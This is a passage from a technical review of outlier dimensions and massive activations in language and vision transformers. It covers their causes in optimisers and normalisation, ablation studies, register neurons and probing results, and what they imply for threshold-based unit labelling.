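All of these 7B models used AdamW, a variant of Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's past gradients. It therefore treats the coordinates separately, whereas the architecture gives them little or no special role. This difference may be why outliers line up with single dimensions.

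Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested other possible causes of the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream dimensions reached magnitudes above 6. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all dimensions. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they applied a random rotation to the trained model's weights, and its loss hardly changed.

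Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation. The residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so no dimensions stood out, but the vectors inside the blocks had tails about as heavy as the original model's. In the second, each read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly disappeared inside the blocks too. Both models performed about as well as the original, so a transformer evidently doesn't need outliers that align with its dimensions. They provisionally attributed the outliers to the Adam optimiser because it seemed the most likely remaining cause, but they didn't train a model with a different optimiser.

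In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. The two runs had the same architecture, data and final loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. This is good evidence that Adam causes outlier dimensions in this small model, but it doesn't show that Adam is enough to produce massive activations in a large one. The size of massive activations varied widely across the 7B runs, even though they used the same optimiser.

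Kaul and colleagues argue that the first token's dominance in attention and the outlier dimensions on all tokens have separate causes. They attribute the former to softmax combined with causal masking. When they lifted the mask for the first ten tokens, the fifth token dominated instead. Their remedy, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

softmax-1(x_i) = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ exp(x_j)).

The attention weights can then sum to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing. They attribute the outlier dimensions to Adam and propose OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated basis and rotates the result back. They trained models of 130 million parameters with each remedy alone, with both and with neither. The table gives the average kurtosis for each case.

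| Training | GPT-2-style, first token | GPT-2-style, other tokens | Llama-style, first token | Llama-style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 and Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Softmax and OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Within each architecture, the perplexities differ by less than 2%. The GPT-2-style results support the argument that the causes are separate, since softmax-1 mainly affects the first token and OrthoAdam mainly affects the others. In the Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam alone changes almost nothing, and the outliers on ordinary tokens disappear only when both are used. If the causes were fully separate, OrthoAdam should have removed those outliers by itself.

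Outliers also depend on whether the normalisation step uses one learned scale for all dimensions, as in all the models in the table, or a separate scale for each. In shorter runs with softmax-1 and a single scale, Kaul and colleagues obtained a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 5 with SGD with momentum and 3 with OrthoAdam, although the SGD run was eight times as long. When they gave each dimension its own scale, as Llama does, the kurtosis was 381 with OrthoAdam and 230 with Adam. Changing the optimiser may therefore not remove outliers from a model with ordinary RMSNorm. Together with Elhage and colleagues' result, this suggests that either Adam or separate scales can be enough to align outliers with dimensions.

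Labels can be unreliable even when kurtosis is 3, because kurtosis compares the entries of one token's vector, whereas a per-unit threshold compares one entry across tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first token's vector in the residual stream has a length of about 2,968. A random rotation would spread this length over 4,096 entries with a root mean square of 46, and the kurtosis would drop to about 3. But if ordinary tokens still had values around 0.5, the first token would exceed the top-quantile threshold in nearly half of all units, instead of in one spiking dimension. OrthoAdam combined with softmax-1 seems to avoid this problem. In a GPT-2-style model with 350 million parameters, the average maximum on the first token fell from about 40,000 to 388, close to the 333 on the other tokens.

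Rotating Adam's updates may make training worse. Kaul and colleagues found no loss of quality, but *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Milder changes can also reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports fewer outliers in a 130-million-parameter model with a lower learning rate or a larger value of Adam's ε, the constant that prevents division by zero.

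Some production systems, such as Kimi and GLM, use Muon instead of Adam, according to *MUON+* (2026). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) classes Muon with the optimisers that, like SGD, do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Models trained with Muon might therefore have fewer outlier dimensions. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in kurtosis between models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam, but fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have outliers.

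### When the spikes develop

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied nine Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has over 150 public checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They ran ten text sequences through at least 37 checkpoints of each model and measured the ratio of the largest activation magnitude in each layer to the median.

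There are no massive activations before training starts. In the middle layers, the ratio rises quickly at first and more slowly later, and in most models it is still rising at the last step, 143,000. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it usually peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. The highest final ratio is 3,200 in the largest model, 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 83 in the smallest, which is far too low to count as a massive activation by the usual definition.

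One formula with five adjustable numbers fits these curves closely:

f(t) = A e^(−λx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀.

Here t is the training step. On average, the curve accounts for 98.4% of the variation (an R² of 0.984). Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five numbers from features such as depth, width and number of heads. They predicted the long-run level K fairly well in held-out layers (R² of 0.85) but could hardly predict γ (R² of 0.06), which largely determines when a peak occurs. They conclude that model design governs the spikes. But the Pythia models vary little in design beyond their size, so the study can't separate the effects of design and training recipe.

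In the 7B experiments, doubling the number of training tokens halved the largest activation, so longer training doesn't always produce larger spikes. The two studies use different measures and training recipes, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but an analyst can't infer the size of a model's spikes from how long it trained.

### Models of equal quality with different labels

Two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in how reliably an activation threshold labels their units. This is an inference, because none of these training studies labelled any units. It also depends on the threshold rule, because even a smaller spike can sometimes cause wrong labels.

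Suppose that in both the 7B baseline and the version with one context-dependent gate per head, the largest activation is a single entry on the first token and all other entries have a root mean square of 0.5. A threshold at 20% of the maximum is 764 in the baseline and 37 in the gated model, so it excludes every ordinary token in both. A per-unit quantile also selects the first token in both. The models differ more after normalisation, which makes the first token's other entries about 119 times smaller than an ordinary token's in the baseline but only six times smaller in the gated model. The first token could therefore enter or leave the masks of many more units in the baseline.

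The effect could be largest when a whole layer shares one threshold. In LLaMA2-13B, outlier dimensions could take up to 98% of the active positions. If a different training recipe produced an equally good model without outlier dimensions, other units would fill those positions, and many more units could receive labels even if they responded to the same concepts as before. A difference in the number of "interpretable units" between two models may therefore partly reflect their training recipes. To test this, researchers would need to train matched models with and without outliers and label both with the same data and threshold rule.

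## Interventions that delete, fix or move the outliers

Researchers can train a model with almost no outliers, but a trained model that has them may rely on them. To test this, researchers change the extreme values while the model runs and measure how much its performance drops. They can set a value to zero to test whether performance depends on it, or to its average over many inputs to test whether performance depends on how it varies with the input.

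### Zero and the mean

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran both tests on two LLaMA2 models. They altered the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model, layer 4 in the 13B model) and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They computed the averages over 100 RedPajama sequences. They also altered the two largest activations at layer 13 of CLIP ViT-L. Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on tests the model was not specifically trained for. For the language models, the table gives the mean over five such tests.

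| Model and measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | Infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, zero-shot accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |
| CLIP ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 75.5% | 59.8% | 75.5% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Random guessing would score about 40% on the five tests, because three of them offer two answers and the other two usually offer four.

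Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, like the constant b in y = Wx + b. Later layers depend on these values being present, even if they don't change with the text. If the values signalled a concept, replacing them with an average should have removed the signal and hurt the model.

This argument depends on where the spikes occur as well as on their size. If a perfect lamp detector had a value of 10 on every lamp and 0 everywhere else, setting its active values to their mean would change nothing. The mean test fixes the size of the spikes but leaves them on the same tokens, and a threshold label depends on which tokens spike. This makes no difference in LLaMA2-13B, where the first token spikes in every text and no other token does. The evidence is weaker for LLaMA2-70B, which spikes on some number tokens and not on others. Even if a mean test on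 that model did no harm, later layers might still use the location of the spikes.

In vision transformers with registers, Mingjie Sun and colleagues fixed whole vectors by replacing every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2, and not at all in three sizes of MAE, whose unused extra token acts as a register. Even if a probe can read information about the image from a register, classification in these models evidently doesn't depend on that information.

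Shi and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-4B: after the spike appears, the first token's vector has nearly the same length and direction for inputs from different tasks. This holds even though the model adds no start-of-text marker, so the first token itself differs between inputs. But a few huge entries dominate both measures, so the thousands of smaller entries may still vary.

### What the constant does

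The constant seems to act through attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split each attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. Within a layer, the spike tokens' part was nearly the same for every later token and across different short prompts, so the spike tokens in effect add a fixed vector to the output.

If massive activations serve to supply a constant, a model with a built-in constant should not need them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had one extra learned key and value, independent of the input. It had no massive activations, and its validation score matched the standard model's. Massive activations remained when they instead fixed the extra key and value at zero, which is equivalent to softmax-1, or added a learned constant directly to the attention output. Adding the constant directly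 should have worked if heads only needed a constant. A head may also need to control how much of the constant it adds, which the extra learned key makes possible.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues instead that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the others. In its interventions, removing the sink token's value vector could restore attention sinks. This result is consistent with the gated models described earlier, in which strong sinks remained after the largest activations had shrunk.

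### Some models don't need their spikes

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zero and mean tests on a wider range of models, this time with a start-of-text marker. The table shows WikiText perplexity for some of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
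| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Setting the values to their mean is harmless in every model in the table, but the damage from zeroing ranges from slight to total, even within the Gemma-2 family.

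Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models are harmed by zeroing their spikes. Zeroing tends to do more harm when the spikes rise within a few early layers, stay level and then drop sharply near the end, but Gemma-7B is an exception. Whether zeroing harms the model hardly matters for labelling, because a first-token spike in GPT-2 ranks at the top of its unit's values either way.

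### Why zeroing can exaggerate

Setting the spikes in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to zero raises its perplexity to about 800 times the size of its vocabulary, which is about 33,000 tokens. A model with no information could still give every token the same probability, and its perplexity would then equal the vocabulary size, so lost information alone can't explain the result. The altered model concentrates its probability on wrong tokens, which suggests that zeroing has pushed its later layers into states that never occurred in training.

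Normalisation helps explain how so few numbers can do this. In LLaMA2-7B, the two spikes on the first token cause RMSNorm to divide all 4,096 of that token's entries by about 46. If the other 4,094 entries have a root mean square of 0.5, removing the spikes lowers the divisor to 0.5, so those entries reach the next block 93 times larger than usual.

Replacing the spikes with their mean disturbs the model much less than deleting them, because the spikes barely vary. If both spikes on a token grow by the same proportion, RMSNorm cancels nearly all of the change.

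Partial interference can even slightly improve a model's performance. Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions with the largest learned scales in the attention input, to make the spike token's direction less fixed. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 without further training. This shows that a model can rely on a spike token without requiring its exact vector.

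### Deleting whole dimensions in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied outlier dimensions instead of single spikes, mainly in BERT and its relatives, which are older language models trained to fill in missing words. These models apply LayerNorm to each layer's output, so setting a dimension's learned scale γ and offset β to zero removes that dimension on every token.

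The researchers selected dimensions in which both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers, but relaxed this rule for BERT-large and RoBERTa. In BERT-base, the original rule selects dimensions 308 and 381. Deleting both in all 12 layers changes 48 of roughly 110 million weights. The table compares the cross-entropy loss on WikiText (lower is better) after deleting the outliers with the loss after deleting an equal number of random dimensions.

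| Model | Dimensions deleted | Weights changed | Loss, unchanged | Loss, outliers deleted | Loss, random dimensions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 32 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

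The increase in RoBERTa's loss is equivalent to perplexity rising from 7 to about 2,600. Large weights alone do not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scales in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with their matching offsets, the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest offsets and their matching scales raised it to 3.42. The damage also depends on the outliers occupying the same dimension in layer after layer, since deleting them in the last layer alone did little harm.

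The two outlier dimensions in BERT-base matter most for different tasks. After fine-tuning, deleting dimension 308 lowered the score on a sentence similarity test by 23.4 points, but lowered the score on a grammatical acceptability test by only 2.2. Deleting dimension 381 lowered the similarity score by 4.4 points and the acceptability score by 22.2. The dimensions may carry different kinds of content, or they may be two constants that different parts of the network depend on.

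Setting the outlier dimensions to their means could help separate these explanations, but Kovaleva and colleagues only tested setting them to zero. They found abnormally large values in these dimensions on up to 95% of WikiText tokens, so each dimension may combine a large constant with smaller variation that depends on the text. Zeroing removes both, whereas setting the dimension to its mean would remove only the variation. A per-unit quantile threshold shifts with the constant, so only the variation determines which tokens exceed it. The BERT results therefore show that the dimensions are important, but not whether the variation that determines their labels is important.

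Fine-tuning can largely make up for the loss. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both dimensions before fine-tuning BERT-base, its scores ended 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal. This suggests that the rest of the network can replace most of what the outliers hold. The evidence is weak, though, because even a BERT with random starting weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

The effect also occurs in other architectures, but its size varies. Deleting two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In a GPT-2 with 770 million parameters, deleting one dimension from the feed-forward output weights raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but deleting six multiplied perplexity by more than 300. These results are compatible with the finding that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations is harmless, because Owen and colleagues altered a few values at one layer,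 while Kovaleva and colleagues altered whole dimensions throughout the model.

### Moving outliers around an image

The mean test can't show whether an outlier's location matters, so an experimenter has to move the outlier to find out. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues did this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

High-norm patches appear in this model after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, fewer than ten neurons in that block had consistently large values on the highest-norm patch. These neurons also activated strongly on the other high-norm patches in the same image, but very little almost everywhere else.

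Jiang and colleagues then searched the preceding layers for neurons that determine where the outliers will appear. In each image I_i, they marked the set O_i of patches whose vectors were longer than 75. They gave neuron n in layer ℓ the score

score(ℓ, n) = (1/M) Σ_i (1/|O_i|) Σ_{p ∈ O_i} a_{ℓ,n}(I_i, p),

where M is the number of images and a is the neuron's value at patch p. This is the neuron's average value on high-norm patches. They kept the ten neurons with the highest scores in layers up to layer 5 and named them register neurons. The score takes no account of ordinary patches, so a neuron that is active everywhere could also rank highly. The evidence that these neurons create the outliers comes from intervening on them.

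To move an outlier, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest value in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had a high norm and drew the class token's attention, while the original high-norm patches became ordinary. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

Random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect, even when the researchers set them to the register neurons' high values. The effect must therefore depend on a neuron's output weights as well as its value. Register neurons have unusually large output weights into a few residual-stream dimensions, such as 408 and 579. In this respect they resemble the feed-forward neurons that write the spikes in Llama models.

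Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original 71.3%. When they moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. So the model needs the outliers somewhere, but not on the patches where they normally occur, which the mean test can't show.

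The procedure also worked in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, where the outliers appear at layer 17 and the researchers used 45 register neurons.

An outlier's position does matter for the patch it occupies, because turning a patch into an outlier evidently hides its content from the rest of the network. CLIP models often misclassify a photograph when someone has written a misleading word across the object. Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the written words in about 1,000 such images, and the share that fooled the model fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the words reduced it to 7.6%.

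### How Network Dissection would label a register neuron

With 196 patches per image, the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations is about one patch per image. If images have at least one high-norm patch on average, and a register neuron is most active on those patches, they will fill its top 0.5%. The neuron can still look like a promising candidate for a label, because it is inactive on most patches, strongly active on a few, and consistent across images.

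The neuron would then probably get no label, or be mislabelled as a sky detector if enough of its patches fell on sky, as in the earlier calculation. An analyst could catch the error by comparing its activation map with a map of the patch vectors' lengths, because the two nearly match.

An ablation test could make the false label look more convincing. Under Freiesleben's definition, a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit damages the network's handling of that concept. Zeroing the register neurons lowers accuracy overall, so it would probably lower accuracy on pictures with sky. The analyst would also need to show that accuracy falls less on pictures without sky. Even then, zeroing might harm some classes more than others simply because it disturbs the model. Moving the activity to an extra token is a better test because it removes the neuron's response to the sky while keeping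 the model's outliers.

Jiang and colleagues say that the role of register neurons doesn't depend on the image, and that researchers can't find these neurons by correlating their activity with image features. They are right about the role, but the neurons' activity may still correlate with sky or wall, because the outliers tend to fall on plain background.

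## Tests of whether outliers carry concepts

Deleting an outlier can show that a model depends on it, but not what it represents. Researchers investigate what it represents by comparing its value with properties of the input, such as a word's position or frequency. They also train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

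### Position and word frequency in BERT and RoBERTa

An early proposal was that outlier dimensions encode a token's position in the sentence. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT, dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the highest value in every vector, and dimension 77 had the lowest in 88%.

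Both models add a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, and the outliers are already visible in these position vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards. In BERT, only the first position's vector has the outlier, and the outlier spreads to all tokens after the first LayerNorm.

Luo and colleagues then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a token's position. They measured each dimension's contribution by multiplying its value by the probe's weight and taking the absolute value. The outlier dimensions contributed far more than the average dimension. But this measure tends to be higher for any dimension with large values, even a constant one. If dimension 588 were exactly 10 on every token, its measured contribution could be huge, although it couldn't help distinguish positions.

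They also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. The model with position vectors developed an outlier in dimension 81, and the one without them developed none. However, the model without position vectors had a perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other, because it couldn't use word order. It may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. Outliers don't require position vectors, since Llama models have outlier dimensions and encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector.

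Outlier dimensions don't seem to carry word meaning. Luo and colleagues tested how well the similarity between a word's vectors in two sentences predicts whether the word has the same sense in both. Setting the outliers to zero raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, link the outliers to token frequency. They studied RoBERTa's dimensions 77 and 588, which Luo and colleagues also studied, and BERT's dimensions 308 and 381, from *BERT Busters*. At each layer, they correlated the size of a token's value in these dimensions with the token's frequency in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlations were much higher than for random dimensions, and leaving out BERT's special tokens didn't change the overall pattern.

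Frequency may explain why BERT depends on dimension 381. The dimension's correlation with frequency peaks in layers 4 to 6, where deleting it also does the most damage. Frequency is a poor explanation for dimension 308, which correlates with frequency mainly in the early layers but matters most for word prediction near the end of the network.

To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of BERT-medium on altered text. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of how two sentences are logically related, before and after deleting each model's most damaging outlier dimension.

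| Training text | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, outlier deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after sentences, half of all frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

When frequent words were less dominant, the model depended much less on its outliers. This is the best evidence that word frequency helps to cause them, though Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the altered text also made the model worse. The second row is harder to explain, because the separator is one of the most frequent tokens, yet using about a tenth as many separators made deleting the remaining outlier more damaging. The researchers suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

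Word frequency can't be the cause in every model. Puccetti and colleagues found that deleting two outlier dimensions from a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 92.5% to 84.9%. The model's inputs are image patches, which have no word frequencies because they don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

### A push towards frequent words in the last layer

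In newer language models, outlier dimensions in the last layer affect which word the model predicts next. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and compared the predicted next token with the real one (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025). They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. The table shows what happened when they set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero.

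| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted, unchanged | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
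| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, zeroing the outliers made the predictions more varied, while keeping only the outliers made the predictions mostly very common tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, for example, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

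Macocco and colleagues then split each token's score into the part from the outliers and the part from all other dimensions. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outliers still push the prediction towards "the" about as strongly as when it predicts "the", but the other 5,084 dimensions outweigh them. The outliers therefore provide a nearly constant push towards frequent words. Much of this push seems to come from fixed weights, since many of the outlier dimensions have unusually large entries in the last feed-forward block's output weights and in the learned parameters of the final normalisation.

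The other three models don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the outliers' contributions to the favoured tokens sum to almost zero. In Stable LM 2 12B, zeroing the outliers makes predictions less varied.

Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted frequent words more often after they deleted its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and in how each team selected outliers. The interventions also differ. Puccetti and colleagues deleted dimensions in every layer, which disrupts all later processing, and a badly damaged model may predict common words by default. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, so their result is easier to interpret.

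A per-unit quantile threshold would ignore the constant part of a unit's activation and pick up only the variation around it. In some outlier dimensions, this variation correlates with the frequency of the predicted token. The top 0.5% of activations could then come disproportionately from contexts that precede common words, or rare words if the correlation is negative.

### Task labels after fine-tuning

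One outlier dimension can sometimes replace a whole classifier. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They took the dimension with the highest variance across sentences and searched for the threshold that best separated the two answers on training data. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks.

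| Model | Full model | Threshold on one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 scored 91.7% with one dimension and 91.8% with all of them. But using one dimension failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-410M, the single dimension matched the full model on a question-answering task but scored below 50% on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

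These dimensions clearly carry something a person would name, but the result may not apply to outliers in general, for three reasons. Rudman and colleagues define an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance, which excludes a dimension with a huge constant value. They also tested the models after fine-tuning, which trains a model to make the answer easy to read from its final vectors. The highest-variance dimension also isn't always the most informative. In BERT, using that dimension alone for the question-answering task loses about 23% of the full model's accuracy, whereas using the fifth-largest outlier loses only 0.6%. High variance tends to go with high accuracy, but the threshold test doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the dimension tested.

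Network Dissection would miss even a perfect dimension of this type. If half of the reviews are positive and the unit's top 0.5% contains only positive reviews, the IoU is 0.005/0.5, or 0.01, well below the cut-off of 0.04. The IoU is this low because the threshold selects the far end of the range instead of the boundary between the two classes.

### Massive activations

The findings about last-layer outlier dimensions don't apply to massive activations. Macocco and colleagues looked for massive activations in the last layer of their eight models and found none. In the layers that do have them, the evidence that they carry a concept is weak. Nearly any word produces a massive activation in first position, and fixing these activations at their mean doesn't harm performance in the models tested so far.

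The remaining candidate for a concept is the group of tokens that spike later in a text, such as full stops, "and" and "of". Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can store a constant at these tokens with little loss because they carry little meaning. The first token is convenient because it is available at every step of next-word prediction. The need to preserve meaning would also explain why the spikes appear only after a few layers, once attention could have copied a token's meaning elsewhere. Sun and colleagues didn't test these proposals directly.

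If they are right, "word with little meaning" describes the tokens where a spike does little harm, rather than what the spike represents. Mixtral-8x7B supports this, because its spike tokens are mostly in the early part of a long text, whereas a detector for function words should respond to them throughout.

### What probes can read from high-norm patches

The evidence that outliers carry information about the input is strongest for high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors from the largest DINOv2 model. The probes recovered less local information from high-norm patches than from normal ones. One probe identified the position of 22.8% of high-norm patches, compared with 41.7% of normal patches, and its average position error was 5.09 for high-norm patches and 0.79 for normal ones. A second probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had an error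 of 25.23 for high-norm patches and 18.38 for normal ones.

The high-norm patches did better on information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues picked one normal or one high-norm patch at random from each image and trained a classifier to identify the image's class from that patch's vector alone. They did this for 14 data sets, some of which appear in the table with the class token for comparison.

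| Data set | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Flowers | 59.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses patches with redundant content to store and process information about the whole image. The gap on Aircraft is hard to explain otherwise, since a patch of sky shows very little of the aeroplane. In a model trained with one register, the register scored 71.1% on Aircraft, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the matching model without registers.

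Some local information remains, since 22.8% is well above the 0.4% expected from random guessing among 256 positions. Outliers occur more often at the image border, which may explain part of this score but can't explain all of it.

### Registers as fixed biases

Mingjie Sun and colleagues instead interpret registers as mainly supplying a constant. In the last layer of the giant DINOv2 with registers, most of the class token's attention goes to the one register that holds the massive activations. If that register's vector is the same for every image, it works like the extra learned key and value in their small GPT-2. When they replaced the registers with their mean values, ImageNet accuracy barely changed, which supports this interpretation.

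Both interpretations could be right about different entries of the same vector. Suppose a token's vector has one entry fixed at 400 and 1,000 entries that vary with the image and have a typical size of 1. The fixed entry makes up 99.4% of the squared length, so the whole vector looks nearly constant. A linear probe can still predict the image class from the other 1,000 entries. The entry with the extreme value holds no information about the image, which is all in the entries with ordinary values.

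Darcet and colleagues observed a pattern in OpenCLIP that fits this division. Outliers appear as bright spots in maps made from the attention keys and queries, but not in maps made from the values. They saw this in example images and did not measure it. If the pattern holds, the outlying part of the vector would affect how much attention a token receives without being passed on to other tokens.

The division can't fully reconcile the two interpretations, because Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the whole register vector, including its ordinary entries, and ImageNet accuracy didn't fall. The image information in the register may be readable but redundant for classification, since the class token holds it too.

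ImageNet is also a weak test of whether the model uses the information that probes can decode. Probes are more accurate on high-norm patches than on normal ones by only 3 points on ImageNet, compared with 62 on Aircraft. Fixing the registers at their means and measuring the model's accuracy on Aircraft would be a clearer test.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on registers and high-norm patches

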